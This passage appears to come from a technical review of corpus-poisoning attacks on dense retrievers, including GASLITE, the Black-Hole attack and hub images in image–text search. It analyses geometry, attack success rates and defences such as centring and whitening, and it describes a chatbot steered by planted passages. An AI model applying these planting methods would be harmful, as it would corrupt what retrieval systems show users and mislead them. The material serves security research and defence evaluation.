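| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 97.6 | 99.7 | 20.0 | 77.7 |

The hub rarely came first in the bird test, although it had to outrank only 200 items instead of 5,000. On OpenCLIP-ViT it came first for 1.9 times as many queries as the strongest natural hub, compared with 207 times in the caption test on ImageBind. Its high top-ten figures in the bird test are less impressive because ten places are 5% of a collection of 200 but only 0.2% of one of 5,000.

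Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because embeddings cluster by modality. A random image has an average cosine of 0.292 with other images but only 0.014 with captions, so a score that is unusually high in a caption search is ordinary in an image search. They also say that embeddings of a single modality are protected because they tend to be compact. The protection comes from having the genuine items in the same compact region as the queries, since compact queries alone would give a central vector a higher average cosine with them.

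The two tests differ in more than the gap, however. The bird collection is much smaller, all its images have the same general subject, and its queries are photographs instead of sentences. The quality of the model also matters. The hub came first least often on ImageBind and OpenCLIP-ViT, which put the correct species first for about 59% of the bird queries before the attack. It came first more often on the two models that were correct for only 12% and 22%. A fairer comparison would search the same photographs with captions and then with near-duplicate images.

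### The same idea in text retrieval

Zhang and colleagues also made hubs from the captions of other collections and tested them on the MS COCO captions. Hubs made from descriptions of videos ranked first for 35.8% of the captions and in the top ten for 76.8%. With descriptions of sounds, the figures were 10.6% and 41.9%, and with text about birds, 4.8% and 23.0%. Captions on different subjects evidently share part of a region, though an attacker does better by making hubs from queries like the real ones.

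Li and colleagues apply the same idea to text in their work on the Black-Hole attack. They argue that queries have a fairly fixed form, such as a question or the name of something, whatever their subject. Queries from different datasets should therefore lie close together and some distance from the passages, even when one network embeds both.

Li and colleagues tested this on 14 datasets from BEIR. The attacker can't see the stored passages or the real queries, but collects queries from public datasets and embeds them with the model that the target uses. The attacker then plants vectors near the centroids of clusters of these queries, about one vector for every 100 stored passages. Li and colleagues measured the share of all top-ten results that were planted vectors, which is a stricter measure than the success rate.

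The planted vectors took more than 30% of the places on 10 of the 14 datasets. The highest share was 98.3%, on Climate-FEVER, whose queries are claims about the climate. Another of the 14 datasets, FEVER, also consists of claims to check, which may have raised that figure. The share was 81.5% on a collection of 138 million web documents, where most of the surrogate queries came from a separately collected set of web searches.

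On six of the datasets, vectors built from other people's queries did better than vectors built from the target's own passages. If queries and passages occupied the same region, the target's own passages should have been the better guide to where its queries lie.

A test of a possible defence gives more direct evidence that queries and stored passages occupy separate regions. Li and colleagues used a sample of the stored vectors as queries and removed any vector that was retrieved unusually often. On HotpotQA, this filter removed most of the threat from vectors built from passages but barely affected those built from surrogate queries, whose share of the places fell from 93.4% to 91.9%. The surrogate vectors were near neighbours of real queries but evidently not of stored passages. The separation was less clear on MS MARCO, where the same filter cut the surrogate vectors' share from 39.0%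 to 17.4%.

The attack had little effect on SCIDOCS, Quora, TREC-COVID and ArguAna. In these datasets, the average cosine between queries and passages was high, ranging from 0.594 to 0.949. Li and colleagues conclude that the queries and passages nearly overlap, leaving no separate query region for the attack to exploit.

### What the text experiment leaves open

The main weakness of this evidence is that it compares datasets, which differ in many ways besides the gap. Quora's task is to find duplicates of a question, so the stored items are questions too. ArguAna's queries are whole arguments, much like the passages they search. Such queries probably have very close matches in the collection, which would raise their entry thresholds and keep planted vectors out whether or not there is a gap. In a separate analysis, Li and colleagues found that planted vectors took fewer places when a query's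 ten nearest passages were more similar to it. Overlap and strong competition therefore tend to occur together, and comparing datasets can't separate their effects.

The average cosine between queries and passages is also an imperfect measure of the gap because, according to the formula, it has to be compared with the average cosines within each group. Two widely scattered sets could coincide completely and still have a low average cosine with each other. In TREC-COVID, where nearly every text is about one disease, the average could be high just because all the texts are alike.

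The planted items were also vectors that the researchers wrote directly into the database, with no text behind them. An attacker could do the same by tampering with a database or publishing a dataset with ready-made embeddings. An attacker who can only submit text has to find a passage that the encoder places among the queries, and a gap means that the encoder places ordinary passages elsewhere. The gap therefore makes the query region more valuable to an attacker but also harder to reach. Small changes to many pixels were enough to move images most of the way there. For queries about one subject, GASLITE's texts achieved most of the success of inserted centroids, so text can sometimes get close enough. That doesn't show that text can get close enough to the centre of a region that covers every subject.

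Retrievers with two encoders, such as DPR, could also have a gap because the encoders' embeddings can separate during training, even without any difference in the data. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, aligned the two sets of embeddings, and then trained the pair on identical images. After training, a simple linear classifier could tell with 100% accuracy which encoder had produced an embedding. But the two sets were still close together, with a squared distance between their centroids of only 0.06, which is a gap of about 0.24, compared with CLIP's 0.82.

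DPR does not easily fit this explanation, because it retrieved a single planted passage for none of its test queries in the 2023 attack. The gap between its queries and passages may be small, or the attack may have found no text that the passage encoder places near the centre of the queries.

### Changing the gap itself

Some experiments on image–text models change the gap while using the same data. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied collections of both images and texts. CLIP ranked items of the query's own modality too high because they were in the query's region. These items had the advantage that a planted hub would have, though nobody designed them to have it. Removing the gap improved nDCG@10 by up to 26 points.

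Chowers and colleagues closed the gap by shifting the embeddings of one modality towards the mean of the other. On many models, this made rankings more stable against random noise and rewording without reducing accuracy. According to the calculation for ImageBind, the same shift should also remove most of a central hub's advantage. But they studied small disturbances to the embeddings, not planted items, so this is still a prediction.

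Naturally occurring hubs depend on more than the gap between queries and stored items. In *NeighborRetr*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted how often CLIP placed each image among the 15 nearest to a text query. A few images appeared extremely often while many hardly ever did, and the most frequent ones tended to be irrelevant to the queries that retrieved them. In *TowerBridge*, Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) found that such images accounted for 41% of one CLIP model's errors in finding a photograph from a caption.

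Alomari and colleagues reduced these hubs while barely changing the size of the gap. They looked for directions in which captions matched the highest-scoring wrong images more closely than the correct ones, and shrank the embeddings slightly along those directions. Hubness decreased on all 21 CLIP models they tested, and the median share of errors in which a hub was retrieved fell from 28% to 19%.

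Removing the gap made retrieval worse on all of those models, which seems to conflict with the harmless shift that Chowers and colleagues describe. The methods may explain the difference, because a shift moves every embedding in a set by the same amount, while removing a direction also deletes any useful variation along it. Alomari and colleagues found that the directions most closely aligned with the gap carry useful content.

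## Does anisotropy help or hinder a central vector?

Two studies of planted passages seem to disagree about anisotropy. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that retrievers with anisotropic embeddings tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest training for isotropy, an even spread across directions, to deter attacks. Li and colleagues conclude from their analysis of the Black-Hole attack that stronger anisotropy lets more stored points overtake the centre, which would mean that anisotropy protects against the attack.

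Both findings can be right because they use different measures of anisotropy. Ben-Tov and Sharif used the average cosine between random texts, which reflects how far the mean embedding is from the origin. The Black-Hole theorem uses the covariance matrix, which reflects only how unevenly the embeddings vary around their mean.

### Two measures of anisotropy

Two small collections in three dimensions show the difference between high average cosine and uneven variance. The first contains (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). Its mean is (0.8, 0, 0), and a vector planted at (1, 0, 0) has a cosine of 0.8 with all four. The second contains the four vectors (±0.96, ±0.28, 0). Its mean is zero, so any planted vector has an average cosine of zero with them, although 92% of the variance lies in one direction. Only the first collection is anisotropic when measured by average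 cosine, but the second has more uneven variance.

The covariance matrix records how the coordinates vary together around the mean. Its eigenvalues are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. Let m₁ be the sum of the eigenvalues, m₂ the sum of their squares and L the largest one. Li and colleagues define

effective dimension = m₁² / m₂

effective rank = m₁ / L

Effective dimension and effective rank both equal the number of coordinates when all the variances are equal, and both approach 1 as the variance concentrates in a single direction. The first collection has two directions with equal variance and one with none, so both measures are 2. In the second, the effective dimension is 1.2 and the effective rank is 1.1. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes neither measure, so neither can detect a mean offset.

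The two forms are also largely separate in real models. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, estimated the mean embedding of 38 models from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. For five of the models, they measured the cosine between the mean and the direction of greatest variance around it. It was below 0.1 for three models, 0.27 for MiniLM and 0.51 for a Snowflake model. When they did not subtract the mean first, the top direction matched the mean almost exactly on the four models with large offsets, which makes the two forms easy to confuse.

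*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, the source of the correlation between average cosine and poisoning success, also compares that success with IsoScore, which is higher when variance is more even. Across seven retrievers, the correlation with IsoScore was 0.65 on Natural Questions, 0.62 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MS MARCO. Retrievers with more even variance therefore tended to be easier to attack, as the Black-Hole theorem would suggest. But with seven retrievers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so these results are only suggestive.

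### The theorem with uneven variance

The general version of the Black-Hole theorem follows the equal-variance proof and gives the same guarantee for any covariance matrix, provided that

2(m₁ − 2√(m₂t₂)) > (1 − 1/n)(m₁ + 2√(m₂t₁) + 2Lt₁)

Here n, t₁ and t₂ mean the same as before. The left side is again a bound on the squared distance to the nearest other point, and the right side is a bound on the squared distance to the centroid. For one million vectors and δ = 0.01, t₁ is 5.3 and t₂ is 19.1. The table applies the condition to two sets of 768 variances, each scaled to a total variance m₁ of 1.

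| | All variances equal | Ten directions carry half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 768 | about 40 |
| Effective rank | 768 | 20 |
| Left side | 1.37 | −0.78 |
| Right side | 1.18 | 2.26 |
| Condition holds | yes | no |

Even quite mild unevenness breaks the condition. It fails when the top ten directions carry about 8% of the variance, compared with 1.3% if all directions are equal. Real retrievers probably exceed 8%. In *Spectral Tempering for Embedding Compression in Dense Passage Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2026) examined a million embeddings each from MS MARCO and Natural Questions. For every retriever, they found a few directions with large variances, followed by a long tail of small ones.

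The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the centre may still have an advantage when the condition fails. A direct estimate for the uneven example, not a published result, suggests that the centre would still be the nearest neighbour of roughly half of the million points. The exceptions are points far out along the ten main directions, which have closer neighbours there. Uneven variance therefore weakens the centre's advantage considerably but does not remove it.

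### The theorem under cosine similarity

Adding the same offset to every point leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged, so the Euclidean theorem can't show what an offset does. Li and colleagues give a separate argument for cosine similarity. Let a be the length of the centroid after every embedding is scaled to length 1, and let η be a stored point's cosine with the centroid. They compare η with the cosines between that point and the other stored vectors.

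1. The average of those cosines is exactly aη (counting the point itself). The central direction therefore beats the average by (1 − a)η, which Li and colleagues call the centrality gap.
2. A stored vector overtakes the central direction if its cosine with the point exceeds η. If the cosines follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the chance of this is at most about exp(−gap²/2σ²).
3. The variance σ² can't exceed L, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix for the scaled embeddings.
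4. Multiplying by the number of stored vectors gives the expected number that overtake the centre. A standard inequality then turns this into a bound on the share of points for which the centre loses.

If gap² is greater than about 2L × ln(n/(εδ)), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the central direction is the nearest neighbour of at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points. Li and colleagues write the same condition as a minimum effective rank.

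Only the first step is an exact identity. The second step uses a normal distribution as an approximation, which is doubtful in the extreme upper tail, where the nearest neighbour is found, because texts on the same subject can have far higher cosines than a normal distribution would predict. The third step gives a valid but loose bound, because it treats every point as if it lay along the direction of greatest variance. The final condition uses one gap for all points, although η differs from point to point.

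On HotpotQA, Li and colleagues measured a gap of 0.23 for BGE and 0.24 for both Contriever and GTE. These gaps are close to the maximum of 0.25, since the average of η over the stored points is a, and the average gap is therefore a(1 − a), which peaks when a is 0.5. A gap of 0.24 means that a is about 0.4 or 0.6, so all three models have a substantial offset. With that gap, L must be below about 0.00125 for a million vectors with ε and δ both at 0.01. If a is 0.6, the total variance is 0.64, and 768 equal directions would have 0.00083 each, which is below the limit. If ten directions shared half the variance equally, each would have 0.032, about 26 times the limit.

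The gap by itself is a poor measure of risk, because it shrinks again as a approaches 1. The spread of the cosines shrinks even faster. In the simple offset model, where a central passage beats genuine ones whose remaining similarity is below a/(1 + a), the gap divided by the spread is

a/(1 + a) × √(effective dimension)

where the effective dimension is that of the remaining parts of the embeddings. This formula is an extension of the offset model rather than a published result, but it shows how the two forms of anisotropy combine. The first factor grows with the offset, and the second shrinks as the variance becomes more uneven. The table gives the central vector's lead over an average stored vector, in standard deviations.

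| Length of centroid, a | Effective dimension 768 | Effective dimension 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (as for MiniLM) | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.50 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.83 (as for E5) | 12.6 | 2.9 |

The highest of a million draws from a normal distribution is usually almost five standard deviations above the mean. With even variance, a central vector would therefore outrank a million unrelated vectors at the two larger offsets but not at the smallest. With an effective dimension of 40, it would not outrank them at any of the three. Real queries are harder for the attacker because the collection also contains passages about the query's subject.

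### Removing the offset

Researchers need to change the geometry of a single retriever to separate the two forms of anisotropy. The simplest change is centring, which subtracts the average stored embedding from every query and passage embedding. A system that ranks by cosine then scales the centred embeddings back to length 1.

In the offset model, centring removes the central vector's whole advantage. Suppose a is 0.6. A vector planted in the shared direction then has a cosine of 0.6 with every query, while a genuine passage scores 0.49 if its remaining part has a cosine of 0.2 with the query's remaining part. Centring subtracts 0.6 of the shared direction from every vector, which leaves none of it in the queries or genuine passages and 0.4 of it in the planted vector. After rescaling, the genuine passage scores 0.2 and the planted vector scores 0, because it still points in the shared direction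 and the queries no longer have any component there.

Li and colleagues tested centring as a defence against their cluster-based attack, using Contriever embeddings ranked by cosine similarity. The table shows the percentage of top-ten results that were planted vectors, and the recall after centring.

| Collection | Planted, no defence | Planted, after centring | Recall after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
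| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 1.7 | 58.7 |
| MS MARCO | 54.9 | 12.3 | 76.7 |
| Natural Questions | 52.9 | 10.0 | 66.8 |

This is the best direct evidence that the offset helps planted vectors. However, Li and colleagues do not describe an attack rebuilt for the centred embeddings, and an attacker who knew about the defence could target the cluster centres in the new space. Li and colleagues also appear to have used vectors built from stored passages. Vectors built from queries might survive centring better, because subtracting the same mean from queries and passages leaves the gap between them unchanged.

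The low recall may overstate the harm to retrieval. Li and colleagues use exact search as the ground truth for nearest neighbours, so their recall probably counts any change in the results as a loss, even when the new passages are just as relevant. Tests with relevance judgements show better results. Ren and colleagues removed each embedding's component along the mean direction, which is similar to centring, and retrieval clearly improved on 22 of 38 models and clearly worsened on four. Most of the total gain came from five Snowflake models, so the benefit is uneven, but the typical harm is evidently small.

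Li and colleagues tested two other ways of reducing hubs. Z-score normalisation standardises the numbers within each vector, which leaves most of a shared offset in place. It kept recall at 86% to 90%, but planted vectors still took 65% to 83% of the places. The method from *Hubs and Hyperspheres* cut their share to 0.7% on HotpotQA but left it at 47.3% on Natural Questions. Recall fell to between 5% and 11%, too low for the method to be useful for search in this form.

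An attacker should be able to estimate the offset easily. For a multilingual E5 model, Ren and colleagues found a cosine of 0.97 between the mean embedding of English Wikipedia sentences and the mean over ten languages. Adding a retrieval instruction to the text barely changed the mean's direction. Keeping the collection secret would therefore do little to hide the shared direction from anyone who can run the model.

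### Evening out the variance

Whitening subtracts the mean, as centring does, and then rescales the directions so that all of them have the same variance. In theory, these two steps have opposite effects on planted passages. Subtracting the mean removes the offset that helps a vector aimed at all queries, but equalising the variance raises the effective dimension to its maximum, which should help vectors placed at the centres of clusters. None of the whitening experiments described here measured resistance to planted passages, so the net effect is unknown.

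Two papers tested whether whitening improves retrieval, with mixed results. *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval* (2022) applied whitening to RepBERT and to ColBERT, which compares texts token by token. Whitening raised nDCG@10 by 8.5% to 23.3% across three datasets when the models reordered a list of candidates. In code search, *Isotropy Matters* (2024) reports that full whitening greatly improved two models without search training but made two fine-tuned models worse on most datasets. Partial whitening worked better.

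Later results on general-purpose embedding models are less favourable. Ren and colleagues compared several corrections on five models. The table gives the change in average score, in percentage points, across hundreds of tasks, including retrieval and classification.

| Model | Length of mean | Mean direction removed | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 large | 0.85 | +0.62 | −5.18 |
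| Snowflake Arctic M | 0.76 | +0.69 | −0.64 |
| BGE base | 0.59 | +0.23 | −1.79 |
| Nomic v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.64 |

Removing the offset helped slightly or made almost no difference, while whitening hurt every model. The *Spectral Tempering* experiments come closer to isolating the effect of variance because they compare whitening with principal component analysis (PCA), which also subtracts the mean first. The scores below are nDCG@10 on Natural Questions after reducing the embeddings to 768 or 64 dimensions.

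| Retriever | Original | PCA, 768 | Whitening, 768 | PCA, 64 | Whitening, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| Jina-v4 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 56.2 | 43.0 | 49.6 |
| GTE-7B | 66.8 | 67.1 | 64.4 | 50.4 | 52.9 |

At 768 dimensions, subtracting the mean and discarding most of the coordinates barely lowered scores, but evening out the variance (whitening) lowered them by 2.7 to 5.7 points. According to the researchers, the directions with little variance are mostly noise, which whitening amplifies. With only 64 dimensions, the noisy directions are gone and whitening helps.

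Spreading variance evenly across dimensions isn't always desirable for other uses of embeddings either. According to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) showed that greater isotropy does not necessarily improve clustering, and Mickus and colleagues (2024) argued that it conflicts with the tight groups that clustering and classification need. An operator therefore has good reason to remove an offset but little reason to whiten full-size embeddings, particularly as a defence, since none of these studies tested whitening for that purpose.

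### Training for uniformity

Ben-Tov and Sharif suggested changing the training rather than the finished embeddings. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* tested a change of this kind by penalizing average cosine while fine-tuning the smallest Qwen3 retriever on MS MARCO. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, the average cosine fell from 0.80 to 0.14, and nDCG@10 stayed at 35.5.

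They conclude from tests with altered queries, such as misspellings and paraphrases, that the penalty alone doesn't make a retriever robust. They report no attack with planted passages on the retrained model. The offset model predicts that the penalty would help against such an attack, because it would lower the limit a/(1 + a) from 0.47 to 0.27. The retrained model's failure to handle misspellings better isn't evidence against that prediction.

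*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that encouraging isotropy while fine-tuning language models raised the intrinsic dimension of their representations and lowered their performance. Intrinsic dimension is not the same as effective dimension, but if the two rise together, training for isotropy would strengthen one advantage of a central vector while removing another.

### An experiment that would separate the two effects

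A decisive test would use one model and one corpus to compare four versions of the embeddings, with the mean offset present or absent and the variances uneven or even. Researchers would have to rebuild the attack for each version, because a vector close to the old centre may be far from the new one.

Experimenters can test how an offset affects planted vectors by appending the same extra coordinate to every embedding and rescaling to length 1. This doesn't change the order of the genuine results under cosine, so any change in the attack's success would be due to the offset. The variance is harder to isolate, since rescaling directions also changes which genuine passages score highly. The experimenters would need to report retrieval quality and entry thresholds for each version of the embeddings. If the combined formula is right, adding an offset should most help a vector aimed at all queries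 when the variance is spread evenly across directions.

Appending a coordinate would not show how anisotropy affects planted text, because the attacker's passage would receive the same value as every other passage. Testing this requires retrained models. The penalised Qwen3 model already has a much smaller offset with unchanged accuracy on FiQA, so a useful first step would be to run GASLITE against it and the unpenalised model.

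## How many queries can one passage reach?

In published tests, a single planted passage aimed at queries of every kind has reached between 0% and 84% of them. Its reach depends on how varied the queries are, how many genuine passages compete with it, and how closely its text can match the ideal vector.

### One subject or every subject

GASLITE provides the best measurements of breadth, because Ben-Tov and Sharif tested narrow and wide targets on the same collection and nine retrievers. Their narrow targets were eight subjects, such as vaccines, mortgages and Harry Potter, with 116 to 494 queries each. They planted ten passages among the 8.8 million in MS MARCO. Averaged over the eight subjects, at least one planted passage reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine retrievers. On all nine, almost every unseen query had a planted passage in its top 100.

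These percentages are based on few queries. There were 123 Harry Potter queries, half reserved for testing, so a success rate of 50% means about 31 queries, or three for each planted passage. *TROPT* (2026) repeated the Harry Potter test with 62 unseen queries and had success rates of 72% to 76% on two embedding models, one of them a proprietary model whose weights the attacker could not read.

The passages also worked on questions from outside MS MARCO. Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted the ten Harry Potter passages they had made for MiniLM into the novels, then loaded the novels into OpenWebUI, a chat application that looks up three excerpts before it answers. A planted passage was among the three excerpts for 65% of 20 new questions about Harry, compared with 5% when they inserted only the malicious statement. The chatbot's answer was negative about Harry for 35% of the questions.

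Queries on every subject are much harder to cover. One GASLITE passage reached about 0% of the 6,980 test queries on most retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif say that 100 passages reached 5% to 20% on most models, but in their detailed figures only four of the nine retrievers are in that range, with three below it and the two versions of Contriever far above. On aMPNet, the most resistant, the 100 passages together reached about 35 queries.

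Even the successful passages in this test were not universal. The test used one passage for each of 100 groups of queries, so the average passage targeted 1% of the queries. If most of its hits come from its own group, an overall success rate of 5% to 20% means that it reaches 5% to 20% of that group.

Planting more passages raises the attack's success rate. In their 2023 attack on Natural Questions, Zhong and colleagues reached 34.3% top-20 success against ANCE with 50 passages. With up to 500, they passed 50% against retrievers trained with labelled data, such as DPR and ANCE.

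### Choosing the best set of vectors

When a retriever ranks by cosine, a passage enters a query's list if the angle between their directions is within a limit set by the query's entry threshold. The directions within that limit form a cap on the sphere. One passage can enter the lists of several queries if its direction lies where their caps overlap. An attacker who can insert B passages therefore wants to choose B directions so that as many caps as possible contain at least one of them.

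This is a covering problem, and it is surprisingly hard even on a circle. Suppose the attacker can plant two passages, and six queries are at 0°, 30°, 35°, 45°, 50° and 80°. A passage enters a query's list if the two are within 20° of each other, which is a cosine of at least about 0.94.

| Method | Directions of the two passages | Queries reached |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 17.5° and 62.5° | 6 |
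| Greedy | 40°, then 0° or 80° | 5 |
| k-means | 21.8° and 58.2° | 4 |

The greedy method first picks the direction that reaches the most queries, four of the six. The two outer queries remain, and they are too far apart for one passage to reach both. K-means finds the right two groups of three but points each passage in its group's average direction, which misses that group's outer query by less than 2°.

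With thousands of queries in hundreds of dimensions, nobody can check every combination. Ben-Tov and Sharif compare the problem to set cover and conclude that it is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

The printed proof has a gap. It sets every entry threshold to 1, but a vector of length 1 can have a cosine of 1 only with a query identical to it, so no passage in the construction could reach two different queries. The conclusion is still very likely right, because a closely related problem, covering points on a flat surface with the fewest discs of a fixed size, is NP-hard.

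Clustering avoids the difficulty because k-means only has to group similar queries, which it can do without knowing any thresholds.

The greedy method, in the version that Ben-Tov and Sharif found best, needs every query's threshold. It is guaranteed to reach at least 63% as many sample queries as the best choice from its candidates would. In their tests, the candidates were the sample queries themselves, and a single query is usually less central than an average of queries. That may be why k-means generally did better, though on MiniLM the greedy method was ahead by about half a percentage point when the budget was below 100 passages.

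### What a 1% poisoning rate means

In their Black-Hole attack, Li and colleagues usually plant vectors equal in number to 1% of the collection. With full access to the stored embeddings, they first placed all the planted vectors near the overall centroid. They then spread them over the centroids of more than 3,000 clusters instead. According to their summary, this raised the planted vectors' share of the top-ten places from about 30% to roughly 80%.

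The detailed results for the cluster version are lower. The table first gives the percentage of top-ten places that planted vectors took under exact search, then the percentage of queries with at least one planted vector in the top ten.

| Collection | Contriever | BGE | GTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 / 93.4 | 72.7 / 94.4 | 68.1 / 90.4 |
| Natural Questions | 52.9 / 72.6 | 57.9 / 80.3 | 47.2 / 69.9 |
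| MS MARCO | 54.9 / 72.1 | 29.6 / 46.2 | 30.5 / 48.1 |

The average share of places was 55%, and only the HotpotQA results came near 80%. On MS MARCO, the share ranged from 29.6% to 58.4% across the three models and four types of search index. The faster, approximate indexes that large systems use gave no meaningful protection.

Even at one per cent of the corpus, the Black-Hole attack planted many vectors. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) lists 8,841,823 passages in MS MARCO and 2,681,468 in Natural Questions, so the attack planted about 88,000 vectors in MS MARCO and 27,000 in Natural Questions.

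| Attack | Collection | Planted items | Genuine passages per planted item | Queries reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE, one subject | MS MARCO | 10 | 884,000 | over half, on six of nine retrievers |
| GASLITE, all subjects | MS MARCO | 100 | 88,000 | 0.5% to 93.6% |
| 2023 attack, all subjects | Natural Questions | 500 | 5,400 | over 50% on DPR and ANCE (top 20) |
| Black-Hole, clusters | Natural Questions | 26,815 | 100 | 69.9% to 80.3% |
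| Black-Hole, clusters | MS MARCO | 88,418 | 100 | 46.2% to 72.1% |

On Contriever, 100 GASLITE passages reached 93.6% of MS MARCO queries, while 88,418 Black-Hole vectors reached 72.1%. The main reason is probably vector length. Li and colleagues ranked by cosine similarity, which ignores length, while GASLITE attacked Contriever under its usual dot product.

For the version with a single centre, the percentage instead overstates how many vectors are needed. Its vectors are nearly identical and a results list has only ten places, so about ten of them should do as well as 88,000. If the 30% figure held on MS MARCO, those ten vectors would reach at least 30% of queries, far more than one GASLITE passage did on most retrievers. However, Li and colleagues don't break the 30% figure down by dataset or model. It probably varies a great deal, since their tests show the centre's advantage shrinking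 as a collection grows.

They did report how the cluster version depends on the budget, using Contriever. The table shows the percentage of top-ten places taken.

| Planted vectors, as a share of the collection | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41.3 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
| 0.5% | 69.0 | 41.8 | 40.7 |
| 1.0% | 77.0 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| 1.5% | 77.5 | 53.3 | 55.2 |

Even the smallest of these budgets is about 8,800 vectors on MS MARCO. The gains probably stop near 1% because copies at the cluster centres have by then filled the lists. Most clusters held a few hundred to 2,000 passages, so a 1% budget puts around ten vectors in a typical cluster. An attacker who wanted only one place on each list could use fewer vectors.

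The planted vectors have to be at real averages to work. Li and colleagues varied the number of passages that the clustering algorithm used to locate each centre. With one passage per centre, each centre is just the position of an ordinary passage, and the planted vectors took less than 2% of the places, close to what a random 1% of the collection would take. When the algorithm used all the passages, the planted vectors took 77.0% of the places on HotpotQA.

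An attacker with less access also does worse. When Li and colleagues built the planted vectors from a tenth of the stored embeddings, the vectors took 61.9% of the places on HotpotQA but 19.3% on MS MARCO. The MS MARCO figure is about a third of the full effect, which contradicts their statement that a tenth of the data gives more than half.

The attack was much weaker on three older collections, where the planted vectors took between 11% and 26% of the places. The vectors in these collections had 96 to 128 dimensions and did not come from Transformers, the type of network behind modern text encoders.

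### Collection size and entry thresholds

In a larger collection, more passages can score highly, so a query's entry threshold tends to rise. How fast it rises depends on whether the extra passages are related to the query.

For unrelated passages the rise is slow. If their similarities to a query follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the tenth-highest of n is about

threshold ≈ μ + zσ

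where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability 10/n. The table applies this to aMPNet, using the mean of 0.001 and standard deviation of 0.064 that Ben-Tov and Sharif measured for unrelated texts. The thresholds are an illustration, not a measurement.

| Passages in the collection | z | Entry threshold for the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 0.20 |
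| 1 million | 4.3 | 0.27 |
| 8.8 million | 4.7 | 0.30 |
| 138 million | 5.3 | 0.34 |

A central passage is less likely to reach the top ten for a query when the collection contains many relevant passages. The tenth-best result for a question about badgers may be a passage about farming in a small collection, while in a large one all ten results may be about badgers and some may answer the question. A central passage would often outrank the passage about farming but seldom the ones that answer the question.

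Li and colleagues saw this effect when they changed a collection after poisoning it. Deleting up to half of the genuine vectors made the attack slightly stronger. Adding vectors from other datasets, up to half the size of the original collection, barely affected the attack on MS MARCO but cut its share of places on HotpotQA to 33%. They do not explain the difference. HotpotQA may have gained more close competitors because it is drawn from Wikipedia, as are several other common test collections.

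A larger collection is still harder to attack with a fixed number of passages, although another of their results seems to contradict this account. Planted vectors took 64.0% of the places on MS MARCO v2, which has 138 million documents, compared with 54.9% on the original 8.8 million passages. But the attacker presumably still planted vectors equal to 1% of the collection, which would be 1.38 million, almost 16 times as many as before. If the number of clusters grows with the collection, each planted vector competes with about as many nearby passages as it did in the smaller collection.

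Collection size may also explain part of a GASLITE result. Ben-Tov and Sharif made passages from MS MARCO queries and planted them in other collections, where they did especially well on specialised ones such as SciFact, a set of scientific claims. They suggest that passages made from varied queries work well against a narrower set. But SciFact has only 5,183 passages, so a hundred planted passages would be almost 2% of it, and the score needed to enter the top results is probably low.

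### How closely text can approach a target

The attacker chooses the exact position of each Black-Hole vector, but text has to go through the encoder, which may not map any passage to the ideal position.

The simplest test targets a single known query. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran it for 50 queries, and GASLITE's passage ranked first for each on all nine retrievers. The table gives the average cosine with the target query on the five retrievers that rank by cosine. The last column rescales GASLITE's average so that 0 is the unrelated statement's average and 1 is a perfect match.

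| Retriever | Malicious statement alone | Statement plus the query | Statement plus GASLITE text | GASLITE, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 0.618 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| aMPNet | 0.001 | 0.601 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 0.785 | 0.957 | 0.929 |
| E5 | 0.685 | 0.881 | 0.971 | 0.908 |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 0.635 | 0.832 | 0.799 |

Text can evidently come very close to a query's embedding, even when it has to begin with an unrelated statement. aMPNet is among the easiest retrievers in which to match a single query this way, but the hardest to attack with a few passages aimed at many queries. Its resistance must come from the wide spread of its queries and their high thresholds, not from difficulty in finding suitable text.

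A centroid, unlike a query's embedding, may not be the embedding of any text. This evidently matters little for queries about one subject, since GASLITE achieved most of the success of the perfect attack, which plants the centroids themselves.

The "perfect" attack is not a strict upper limit. As in the example on the circle, a group's centroid may reach fewer queries than a point slightly to one side. For dot-product retrievers, Ben-Tov and Sharif also had to choose a length for the ideal vectors, and they chose one greater than that of 99% of genuine passage vectors. GASLITE's text can produce longer vectors, and on Contriever-MS it did better than the perfect attack.

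They also used ideal vectors to estimate how well larger budgets, such as 1,000 passages, could work against queries on all subjects. This estimate assumes that text embeddings can get as close to the centroids of these queries as they do to the centroids of queries on one subject.

On BGE-large, Pathak and Sharma produced passages of only 32 tokens that had an average cosine of 0.864 with the ideal attack vectors, with a range of 0.84 to 0.89. At that average, if an ideal vector had an average cosine of 0.75 with its queries, the matching passage would average 0.65, assuming the rest of its embedding is unrelated to the queries. Whether this drop matters depends on the entry thresholds.

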